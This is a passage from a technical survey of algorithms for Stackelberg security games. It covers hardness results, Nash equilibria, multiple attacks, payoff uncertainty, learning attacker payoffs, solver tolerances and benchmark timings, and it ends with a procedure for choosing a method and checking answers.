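The defender can get v / (3v + w) only if v attackers from the first group strike the bonus target, which uses up all the guards. The other two groups then ensure that the permanent guards mark exactly one statement of each pair as false and leave at least one true statement in every clause. So the defender can reach that payoff exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The game needs no large finite numbers, so the problem is strongly NP-hard, meaning it stays hard even when all the finite payoffs are small.

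### The Nash version

If the attackers cannot see how often each target is guarded, the problem seems easier. Li and colleagues give an algorithm that starts with no guards and gradually adds guard time, keeping both sides in equilibrium throughout. As coverage changes, each type's attacks have to shift among its equally good targets so that the defender stays willing to split the guards' time. Finding these shifts is a network flow problem. Each step is fast, and few steps were enough in the experiments, but the only proved limit on the number of steps is exponential, though no family of games is known to need that many.

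In a note of October 2026, Conitzer poses the open problem of whether any algorithm always takes polynomial time. The situation is reversed in ordinary payoff tables, where the best commitment is easy to compute and a Nash equilibrium is thought to be hard. In the blog post *More on AI and math*, Conitzer reports that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did not solve the open problem. No answer seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

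Nash equilibria are always interchangeable with one attacker type but not always with several, although Li and colleagues state that they are. A counterexample has one guard, three targets P, Q and R, and three equally likely attacker types. Guarding a target raises the defender's payoff from an attack there by 1. Type 1 gets 4 from attacking P if it is unguarded and 0 if it is guarded, and the corresponding payoffs for Q are 3 and 2. Type 2 has the same payoffs with P and Q swapped, and type 3 always attacks R.

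| Equilibrium | Coverage of P, Q, R | Type 1 strikes | Type 2 strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | P (3.2, against 2.8 at Q) | Q |
| Second | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | Q (2.6, against 2.4 at P) | P |

In both equilibria, each target is attacked a third of the time, so the defender is indifferent between all splits of the guard's time. But the first coverage and the second set of attacks do not form an equilibrium, because type 1 would be attacking Q for 2.8 when it could get 3.2 from P. Interchangeability fails here only because the defender's gain from guarding is exactly equal at all three targets. Conitzer's note claims interchangeability only for generic games, where such ties do not occur, and credits that result to ChatGPT-6 Astra.

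### Several attacks at once

An attacker who can strike k targets chooses the k that are worth most to them. The threshold is now the value of the kth-best target, and some of the other chosen targets may be worth more.

*Security Games with Multiple Attacker Resources* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2011) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for finding a Nash equilibrium of this game. The algorithm also adds guard time gradually. In the four-target game with one guard and two attacks, for example, the attacker initially strikes A and B.

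| Guard time used | What happens | Coverage of A, B, C, D at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | The guard goes to A, where coverage helps the defender most, until A is worth no more than C | 0.4, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Some attacks move from A to C, and the guard turns to B until B is also worth 4 | 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0 |
| 0.6 to 1 | The attacker always strikes C and splits the other attack between A and B, and so does the guard's remaining time | 0.6, 0.4, 0, 0 |

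At the end, C is worth 4 to the attacker, A and B are worth 2, and D is worth 1. The attacker always attacks C, but the defender never guards it. The attacker attacks A with probability 5/11 and B with probability 6/11, so a guard at either improves the defender's total by 60/11, or about 5.45. A guard at C would improve it by only 5. With a single attack, the defender never left the attacker's favourite target unguarded if a guard there could help.

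The best commitment can differ from the Nash strategy, as in the earlier example with two attacks, and is harder to find. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr proved that computing it is NP-hard. The hardness is weaker than with several types because it comes from large numbers in the payoffs, so a method could still be fast when the payoffs are small whole numbers. Li and colleagues show that one linear program per target is again enough if the attacker can put everything into one target.

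*Additive Security Games* classifies targets by whether the defender never, sometimes or always guards them, and whether the attacker never, sometimes or always attacks them. If no two payoffs are equal, only seven kinds of Nash equilibrium are possible. The paper gives explicit formulas for each kind, and an algorithm whose running time grows as the cube of the number of targets. The gradual method takes only quadratic time, but it doesn't reveal the structure of the equilibria. If guarded targets are worth nothing to the attacker, only five of the seven kinds remain, and the new algorithm also takes quadratic time.

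These results require the payoffs from separate attacks to be additive. Payoffs are not additive if, for example, two power lines back each other up, so that cutting both does far more than twice the damage of cutting one. Finding an equilibrium is then NP-hard in general.

### Payoffs within ranges

Experts may be able to say that a successful attack on A is worth between 7 and 9 to the attacker, but not how likely each value is. *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty* (Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich, 2013) models a defender who has such a range for each of the attacker's payoffs and maximises the worst outcome that the ranges allow.

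For a given coverage vector, each target has a lowest and a highest possible worth to the attacker. Let R be the largest of the lowest values. The attacker can be sure of getting at least R, so a target can come under attack only if its highest possible worth is R or more. The defender wants every such target to give at least some payoff P. Listing all the possible sets of such targets would take exponential time, but for any coverage vector a single target sets R, and there are only n candidates for it. The method therefore searches for P by repeated halving:

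1. Guess P, and pick a target j that is to set R.
2. Give j the least coverage at which an attack there is worth P to the defender. This fixes R.
3. At every other target, work out the coverage that makes an attack worth P to the defender, and the coverage that brings its highest worth down to just below R. Use the smaller of the two. If its lowest worth would then be above R, add coverage until it is not.
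4. If the total is at most m for some j, the defender can guarantee P, so try a higher value. If it is above m for every j, try a lower one.

In the four-target game, if A's uncovered payoff lies between 7 and 9 and all other payoffs are known exactly, only j = C matters.

| P | C's coverage | R | Coverage of A | Coverage of B | Total | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.1 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.85 | Yes |
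| −1 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.545 | 0.3 | 1.045 | No |
| −1.25 | 0.15 | 3.25 | 0.523 | 0.275 | 0.948 | Yes |
| −1.125 | 0.175 | 3.125 | 0.534 | 0.288 | 0.997 | Yes |

The search settles at about −1.12. Under the ordinary solution of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an attack on A could be worth 3.5 to the attacker, and the defender would then get −4. Protecting against that lowers the defender's payoff by only 0.12. Each guess takes about n² steps, and halving the permitted error in P takes one more guess.

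The submitted version of the paper has errors that need correcting before anyone programs this from it. Its coverage formulas give one minus the correct fraction, so C's coverage at P = −1.125 would be 0.825. It also computes the midpoint of the search range as half the difference between the endpoints instead of half their sum.

If every payoff is uncertain by the same amount e in either direction, the attacker may strike any target that appears to be within 2e of the best. The defender then faces the same problem as with an attacker who accepts any target within δ = 2e of the best. With e = 0.5, the solution is the robust coverage for δ = 1 in the previous section, which guarantees the defender −1.5.

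### Several uncertainties together

Guards may also arrive late, and the attacker may misjudge how often they come. Nguyen, Jiang and Tambe (2014) combine these errors with uncertain payoffs in *Stop the Compartmentalization*. Suppose that in the four-target game the real coverage can differ from the plan by up to 0.05, and the attacker's estimate can differ from the real coverage by up to another 0.05. Under the plan of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the attacker could value A and B at anywhere from 2 to 4 each, C at 2.5 to 3.5, and D at 1 at most. R is therefore 2.5, and the attacker could choose A, B or C. The worst case is an attack on A when its real coverage is 0.45, which gives the defender −4.6.

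The paper's exact method divides the coverage vectors into groups within which the same targets could be attacked. In each group, the defender knows which outcomes to guard against, and the problem is much simpler. The method solves the problem for each group and takes the best result. The number of groups can grow exponentially with the number of targets, so the paper also offers approximate methods for large games.

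*Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) studies risks that nobody can resolve before the attack, such as the weather. A cautious poacher might know of two waterholes, one good in dry weather and the other in wet. Dividing the effort between them gives a steadier return than choosing one, so the poacher may strictly prefer a mixture to any single target. Solving one program per target then misses the attacker's response, and Sinha shows that finding even an approximate solution is NP-hard. In tests with data from Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, more cautious attackers spread their attacks over more places, and the defender had to move patrols in response.

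### Learning the payoffs from attacks

A defender who knows nothing about the attacker's payoffs can still find the points where the attacker is indifferent, by changing the frequencies and watching where the next attack comes. Suppose the defender of the four-target game divides the guard's time between A and B only. The attacker strikes A if its coverage is below 0.4, C if it is between 0.4 and 0.8, and B if it is above 0.8. The defender can locate the first switch by halving: the attacker strikes C at 0.5, A at 0.25, A again at 0.375, C at 0.4375, and so on. Ten attacks pin the switch down to within a thousandth. It gives the equation

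a_A − 0.4 × (a_A − b_A) = a_C,

and the second switch gives a_B − 0.2 × (a_B − b_B) = a_C. If the defender then repeats both searches with the guard at C a tenth of the time, the switches come at coverages of 0.45 for A and 0.25 for B. Together the four equations show that a_A − b_A and a_B − b_B are each twice a_C − b_C. Once the defender fixes a unit and a zero point, which can be arbitrary, they give every payoff at A, B and C. D never comes under attack, so its payoffs don't matter. In general, n targets have 2n payoffs, two of which the choice of unit and zero point settles, so 2n − 2 independent switching points are enough. For 100 targets, that is 198 points and roughly 2,000 attacks.

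Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala (2009), in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*, had worked out this approach for general games. Their method first tries random commitments until it has seen each of the follower's k replies. It then searches along lines between commitments that lead to different replies. A third reply may appear on the way, as C did between A and B, and the search then settles on a different boundary from the one intended. Once it has a point on a boundary, it finds enough neighbouring points to reconstruct the whole of it, and when it has all the boundaries it solves the usual linear programs. The number of observations grows as

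F × k × log k + d × k² × L,

where d is the number of the leader's pure strategies, L is the number of digits of precision, and 1/F is the share of all commitments that the smallest relevant region takes up. Both d and F can be huge. In a security game d is the number of guard assignments, which is why the search above works with coverage probabilities.

The method assumes that the attacker always gives an honest best reply, either because each attack comes from a new attacker or because a single attacker doesn't think ahead. An attacker who knew the defender was using this method could mislead the defender by attacking targets that aren't its best reply for a while. Each observation also requires an attack, which may be tolerable with fare dodgers or poachers but not with bombers.

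Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang (2025), in *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent*, consider a follower who responds to the average of the leader's past play. After 1,000 days, one more day hardly changes the average, so the leader cannot jump between distant commitments as the halving search does. In general games, even getting close to the best commitment can take exponentially many rounds. Their algorithm moves the average in small steps, checks which replies nearby averages would trigger, and stops when no small change would help the leader much. The number of rounds it needs is polynomial in the size of the game but exponential in the precision, and they prove that this exponential dependence is unavoidable.

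Such a search can get stuck at a commitment that is best only in its neighbourhood. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that in security games a local optimum gives the defender as much as the global one. To see why in the simple game, suppose the defender moves a tenth of the way from any coverage vector towards the indifference solution. Under both vectors, no target is worth more to the attacker than the one under attack, so the attacker keeps attacking it. That target now has more coverage, so the defender gains. For example, moving a tenth of the way from an even split between A and B gives coverage of 0.5 on A, 0.48 on B and 0.02 on C. The attacker still strikes C, and the defender's payoff rises from −2 to −1.9.

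This reasoning applies only when the attacker's level is above its lowest possible value, and it can fail if a target needs a permanent guard. In the game with targets X, Y and Z, the wasteful strategy gives the defender −4 and no small change improves on it, although the defender could get −4/3 with a different strategy.

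## Choosing a method by cost and exactness

ORIGAMI, the linear programs and ERASER all give the same answer for the four-target game. On larger games they differ greatly in how much time and memory they use, and in how close their answers come to the exact one. They also solve different classes of games, and the methods that use the least time and memory need the strongest assumptions. In the table, n is the number of targets, m the number of guards and K the number of attacker types.

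| Method | Games it solves | Theoretical cost | Memory | Exactness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One linear program per target, listing every assignment | Any finite game with one attacker type | Polynomial in the number of assignments, which can be astronomical | n payoffs per assignment for each player | Within the solver's tolerance |
| One compact linear program per target | Each guard covers one target; any payoffs; linear side constraints | n programs, each polynomial | A few numbers per target, or per guard and target if guards differ | Within the solver's tolerance |
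| One integer program, such as ERASER | The same games, and several attacker types | At most about 2n linear programs for one type; exponential in K | A few numbers per target and type | Tolerance, rounding margin, gap and large constant |
| Attack-set algorithm | The simple game only, with minimum coverages at single targets if needed | O(n²) for ORIGAMI, O(n log n) or O(n) for later versions | Four payoffs per target | Exact in fractions |
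| Column generation, such as ASPEN | Guards who cover whole schedules | Exponential in the worst case | Only the assignments generated so far | Within tolerance, if the last search for a missing assignment is exact |

The figure of 2n for ERASER holds because the attacker strikes exactly one target. Once the solver fixes one yes/no variable at 1, all the others must be 0, so the search has at most n endpoints. With K attacker types, there can be n^K endpoints.

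### Exact answers and tolerances

The indifference method uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and comparison, so if the payoffs are fractions, the attacker's level and the coverages are too. A program that calculates in fractions therefore makes no rounding errors. The fractions also stay short. If the attacker's payoffs are whole numbers between −100 and 100, then a_t − b_t is at most 200, and every term in the formula for u can share one denominator, the least common multiple of the numbers from 1 to 200. That denominator has 90 digits, regardless of the number of targets. The only precaution is to enter a payoff such as 0.1 as 1/10, because standard floating-point numbers cannot represent 0.1 exactly.

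Linear programming solvers normally work with rounded numbers and accept small constraint violations, typically those below a millionth. This matters in security games because the optimal defender strategy nearly always leaves the attacker indifferent between several targets. Suppose a solver returns a coverage of 0.2000001 instead of 0.2 for C in the four-target game. An attack on C is then worth 2.9999995 to the attacker, while attacks on A and B are worth 3. The solver still treats C as a best response and reports a defender payoff of about −1. A second program that recalculates the attack set without a tolerance finds only A and B, and reports −3.

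Rounding the final coverages has the same effect on a larger scale. In the game with one guard and three targets worth 6, 4 and 3 to the attacker, the exact coverages are 5/9, 1/3 and 1/9. If the police round these to 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11, attacks on the three targets are worth 2.64, 2.68 and 2.67, so the attack set shrinks from three targets to one. The usual remedy for ties works here too. In the four-target game, setting the coverage at C to 0.1999 makes C better for the attacker than A or B by 0.0005, which is 500 times the usual tolerance, and lowers the defender's payoff by only 0.0005.

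A solver's answer can also lead to an exact one. The constraints that bind at the solution are equations, which the defender can solve again in fractions before checking the remaining constraints the same way. In the simple game, this second calculation is the indifference method.

Integer programs have further sources of error. ERASER can give wrong answers when its large constant is too small, or when it is large enough to magnify the solver's rounding errors. Solvers also usually stop once a solution is within 0.01% of the best bound, before proving it optimal. The gap this allows depends on where the defender's payoff scale has its zero. Adding 100,000 to all of the defender's payoffs in the four-target game does not change the game, but 0.01% is now about 10 units, and the payoffs range over only 14. With the smallest safe constants, ERASER's first bound is about 3.9 on the original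 scale. A solver that first found the best strategy for an attack on A, worth −4, could stop there, because the gap of 7.9 is within the limit. Setting the permitted gap to 0, or at least specifying it as an absolute amount, avoids this.

### Linear programming in strongly polynomial time

Until November 2026, the number of steps in every known polynomial-time algorithm for linear programming depended partly on how many digits the program's numbers had. A polynomial-time algorithm is strongly polynomial if its number of arithmetic operations depends only on the number of unknowns and constraints. Whether linear programming had such an algorithm was among the best-known open questions in optimisation.

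An OpenAI model has now found one. Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the news marks the end of an era for the field. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that a computer has checked the proofs.

*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) also reports a result about the simplex method, the classic way to solve linear programs. The solutions that satisfy a program's constraints form a many-dimensional shape with flat sides, and the simplex method moves along its edges from corner to corner until it reaches the best one. The conjecture was that a fairly short path exists between any two corners. Since it is false, some linear programs force the method to take a very long path from some starting corners, whichever edges it follows.

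For the compact programs, the defender can now find an exact best commitment in a number of operations that depends only on the numbers of targets, guards and constraints. This was always true of the indifference method, since it only sorts and adds. The new guarantee doesn't help with games that are hard because they have too many assignments or too many combinations of attacker types. A better worst-case guarantee also doesn't necessarily make an algorithm faster on ordinary problems.

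### Running times in 2009

Kiekintveld and colleagues tested their algorithms on a machine with two 3.2 GHz Xeon processors and 2 GB of memory, using the solver CPLEX 9.0 with its default settings. Unless they state otherwise, each result is an average over 20 random games. They compared their algorithms with DOBSS, then the fastest general method, which needs an unknown for every pairing of a guard assignment with a target.

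With 5 guards and 20 targets, DOBSS took 4.68 minutes on average and ERASER took 0.002 seconds, about 140,000 times less. There are 15,504 ways to place 5 guards at 20 targets, and DOBSS has an unknown for each pair of placement and target, or about 310,000 in total. Memory became the limit before running time did, and the researchers could not complete games that needed more than about 1 GB. If the memory needed grows in proportion to the number of unknowns, a machine with 32 times as much memory could handle only 34 targets instead of 20.

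The larger tests did not include DOBSS. With 25 guards and 3,000 targets, which allow more than 10^60 assignments, ERASER took 13.3 minutes and ORIGAMI took seconds. Further tests compared ORIGAMI with its integer version, ORIGAMI-MILP, on games with up to 40,000 targets and 1,000 guards, and ORIGAMI was faster on the very large ones. In a single trial, ORIGAMI solved a game with 1,000,000 targets and 10,000 guards in 1.51 hours.

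The 1.51-hour runtime is probably due more to the published version of the algorithm than to the problem. The random games had whole-number payoffs, and the attacker's uncovered payoffs lay between 0 and 100. If the largest game came from the same generator, its million targets had only 101 different uncovered payoffs, and the attack set would have contained about 168,000 targets with 17 different payoffs. ORIGAMI would then have made about 14 billion updates, almost all in rounds that leave the attacker's level unchanged. The corrected procedure would need only one sort and about 168,000 short steps. A modern laptop can sort a million numbers in a second or less.

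The researchers also used data from the two applications. The airport game had six dog teams and eight terminals. For the air marshals, they built two one-week examples from public flight schedules and made up the payoffs and the numbers of marshals.

| Problem | Possible assignments | DOBSS | ERASER or ERASER-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles dog patrols | 784 | 0.94 s | 0.23 s |
| Air marshals, small example | About 6,000 | 4.74 s | 0.09 s |
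| Air marshals, large example | About 85,000 | Out of memory after 435.6 s | 1.57 s |

Even in 2009, the choice of method hardly mattered for a game the size of the airport's, and listing every assignment was practical. The averages are over 20 runs of the same game, so they reflect variation in the computer's timing but not differences between games.

Another 2009 comparison, of ERASER-C with DOBSS, used random games with three types of guard and twice as many schedules as targets, where each schedule was a random pair of targets. ERASER-C was again much faster, but some of its answers may have been wrong. According to the same paper, its coverages may be impossible to carry out if the schedules form an odd cycle, such as targets 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 1. With this many random pairs, there is almost always an odd cycle. DOBSS lists the assignments, so it solved the actual game.

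### Formulations for several attacker types

With one attacker type, theory is mostly enough to choose a method. With several types, every known exact method can take exponential time, so experiments matter more. Casorrán and colleagues compared three integer programs: a compact version of DOBSS, ERASER, and the merged program, which has no large constants. They used Gurobi 6.5.1 on a six-core 3.4 GHz machine with 64 GB of memory.

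In the even games, the worse payoff at each target was a random number between 0 and 5, and the better one was a random number between 5 and 10. In the uneven games, a tenth of the payoffs came from ranges ten times as high.

| | ERASER | Compact DOBSS | Merged program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the program grows as | n × K | n² × K | n² × K |
| Average excess of the first bound, even games | 241% | 39% | 3.1% |
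| Average excess of the first bound, uneven games | 168% | 19% | 0.35% |
| Large even games solved within 30 minutes | 45% | 56% | 95% |

The first bound is the upper limit the solver starts its search with. The large games in the last row had 30 to 70 targets, 6 to 12 attacker types, and enough guards to cover a quarter, half or three quarters of the targets.

The merged program needs many more coverage unknowns to get its tight bound. With 70 targets and 12 types, it has 58,800, whereas ERASER has 70. Each step of its search therefore takes longer, and ERASER is faster on easy games. Among even games with 10 to 50 targets and 2 to 8 types, ERASER was the fastest on about 80% but the slowest on the hardest 5%. It was also the fastest on most of the uneven games, which were easier for all three programs, and the merged program overtook it only on the hardest of those. A defender with a few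 types can reasonably try ERASER first and switch if it has not finished after a few minutes.

Like a solver's gap, the percentages in the table depend on where zero falls on the payoff scale. They make sense here because all payoffs are positive. In the four-target game, where the optimum is −1 and ERASER's first bound is about 3.9, the excess would be 490%. The percentages are useful for comparing programs on the same games, but not for comparing one set of games with another.

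In their 2024 paper on targets that cost different amounts to guard, Bustamante-Faúndez and colleagues tightened the constants without making the program much larger. In the four-target game, ERASER's limit on the defender's payoff at C uses a single constant of at least 6, whichever other target the attacker strikes. The new constraint uses 4 for A, 6 for B and 3 for D, which makes the limit tighter when the solver considers fractional attacks, such as half on A and half on D.

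They built this into branch-and-price, which generates guard assignments as needed while branching over the targets each attacker type might strike. They tested it on 45 games with 20 to 40 targets and 2 to 6 attacker types, allowing one hour per game on a 2.5 GHz Intel i9 machine with 32 GB of memory. The new constraints raised the share of games solved from about 90% to 98%. On the games solved in time, the solver took 19% as long as it did with the old constraints and generated about half as many assignments. Another method, which had to list every feasible assignment, could handle only 10 to 15 targets. Branch-and-price solved all of these smaller games within 105 seconds each, while the other method solved 80% of them in that time.

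Their work also shows that branch-and-price can wrongly discard a branch that seems to have no solution only because the solver has not yet generated the right assignments. Suppose the solver has generated only one assignment in the four-target game, which puts the guard at A. The program for C then has no solution, since an unguarded B is worth 6 to the attacker and C at most 4. Discarding C would leave the defender with −3 instead of −1. Bustamante-Faúndez and colleagues avoid this error by starting with enough assignments, including one for each target that protects only that target. They also tried searching for an assignment that would give each failed branch a solution, but this slowed the solver down.

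A quick greedy rule searches for new assignments first, and an exact solver runs only when the rule finds nothing. Any assignment the rule finds is progress, but the exact solver is needed to show that the current lottery is optimal because the rule can miss useful assignments.

### What random test games hide

Most of these timings come from games with independent random payoffs, which are unlike real ones in several ways.

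Randomly generated test games rarely have targets that need a permanent guard. The 2009 generator gave the attacker a payoff of at most 0 for attacking a covered target and at least 0 for an uncovered one. A permanent guard can therefore be necessary only if the attacker's expected payoff falls to 0 or lower, which takes about one guard for every two targets. The large tests had 25 guards for up to 3,000 targets, so they never reached the part of ORIGAMI that handles permanent guards. Most of the errors in the published algorithms are in that part. A program can therefore pass thousands of these tests and still fail at an airport where one terminal is worth attacking even under full guard.

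Independent payoffs for the two players also make the defender's position look too good. A large attack set then almost always contains some target that the defender hardly minds losing, and the strong tie-breaking rule sends the attacker there. In real settings, a target that is valuable to the attacker is usually valuable to the defender as well. This correlation doesn't affect ORIGAMI's running time, because the algorithm doesn't use the defender's payoffs, but it does affect the bounds in an integer program.

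Randomly generated costs and schedules may also be unrealistic. In the 2024 experiments, the cost of guarding a target was a random number between 1 and 100, unrelated to its payoffs. The game contains a packing problem, and such problems tend to be easier when cost and value are unrelated. At a real airport, the largest terminal is probably both the most valuable and the most expensive to guard. Random schedules may combine places that no guard could visit in one day, though the map-based test games from *GUARD* avoid this. Anyone choosing a method for a particular site would learn more from testing it on a few hundred variations of the site's own estimated payoffs than from any of the published averages.

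### A decision procedure

The questions below start with the features that rule out the most methods. The defender can stop at the first "yes".

1. Are there only a few thousand guard assignments? If so, list them all and solve one linear program per target, or DOBSS if there are several attacker types. This allows for schedules, different abilities and unusual payoffs all at once, and the solution is already a lottery over real assignments.
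2. Can the attacker strike several targets at once? If the number of combinations is small, solve one compact linear program for each, with constraints that make every target in the combination at least as attractive as every target outside it. For two attacks on 20 targets, that is 190 programs. For many attacks, finding the best commitment is NP-hard.
3. Can a guard cover several targets in one assignment, or do targets cost different amounts to guard? If the schedules belong to one of the polynomial cases, use a compact program with the extra constraints that make its coverages implementable. Otherwise use column generation, or branch-and-price if there are also several attacker types.
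4. Are there several attacker types? With 10 targets and two types there are only 100 combinations, so one linear program for each is enough. For more, use the merged program with integer variables, or ERASER with the smallest safe constants if the merged program is too large.
5. Do guards have different abilities, does a rule link the coverage of different targets, or does a guard somewhere help the attacker or hurt the defender? Solve one compact linear program per target, or the merged program, which needs no integer variables here.
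6. If none of these applies, the game is the simple one. Use the attack-set procedure, in fractions.

If the defender doubts the payoffs or the attacker's precision in the simple game, the robust searches from the last two sections replace the attack-set procedure and are still fast. In more complicated games, an exact robust solution may be infeasible to compute. It is then more practical to solve the ordinary game and test how much the defender loses when the attacker picks a target slightly worse than its best one.

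### Checks on the answer

Whichever method the defender uses, a few checks take little time and catch most mistakes.

- Recalculate both players' payoffs from the coverages, in fractions and with a separate program. No target should be worth more to the attacker than the intended one, apart from the solver's tolerance. In the simple game, the four conditions given earlier prove that the answer is optimal.
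- If guards follow schedules, work out the lottery and add up the coverage it gives each target. This check catches ERASER-C's error in the five-flight example from Jain and colleagues.
- Compare the defender's payoff with a lower and an upper limit. It can't be worse than the best fixed assignment. If guards always help the defender and hurt the attacker, it can't be better than the attack-set procedure gives when the defender ignores schedules and side constraints but allows at least as much total coverage.
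- Change the scales and solve again. If the defender doubles the attacker's payoffs, or adds 1,000 to all of them, the defender's payoff should stay the same. If it changes, a tolerance or a large constant is probably to blame.
- Reduce the coverage of the intended target until its advantage is larger than the solver's tolerance and the rounding in the final roster. If it has no coverage to reduce, test whether it is inducible.
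- Before using a program on a real site, run it on small games and compare its answers with those from listing every assignment. These games should include ties and a target that needs a permanent guard, since random games seldom do. The game with targets X, Y and Z, where the defender should get −4/3, exposes most of the published errors.
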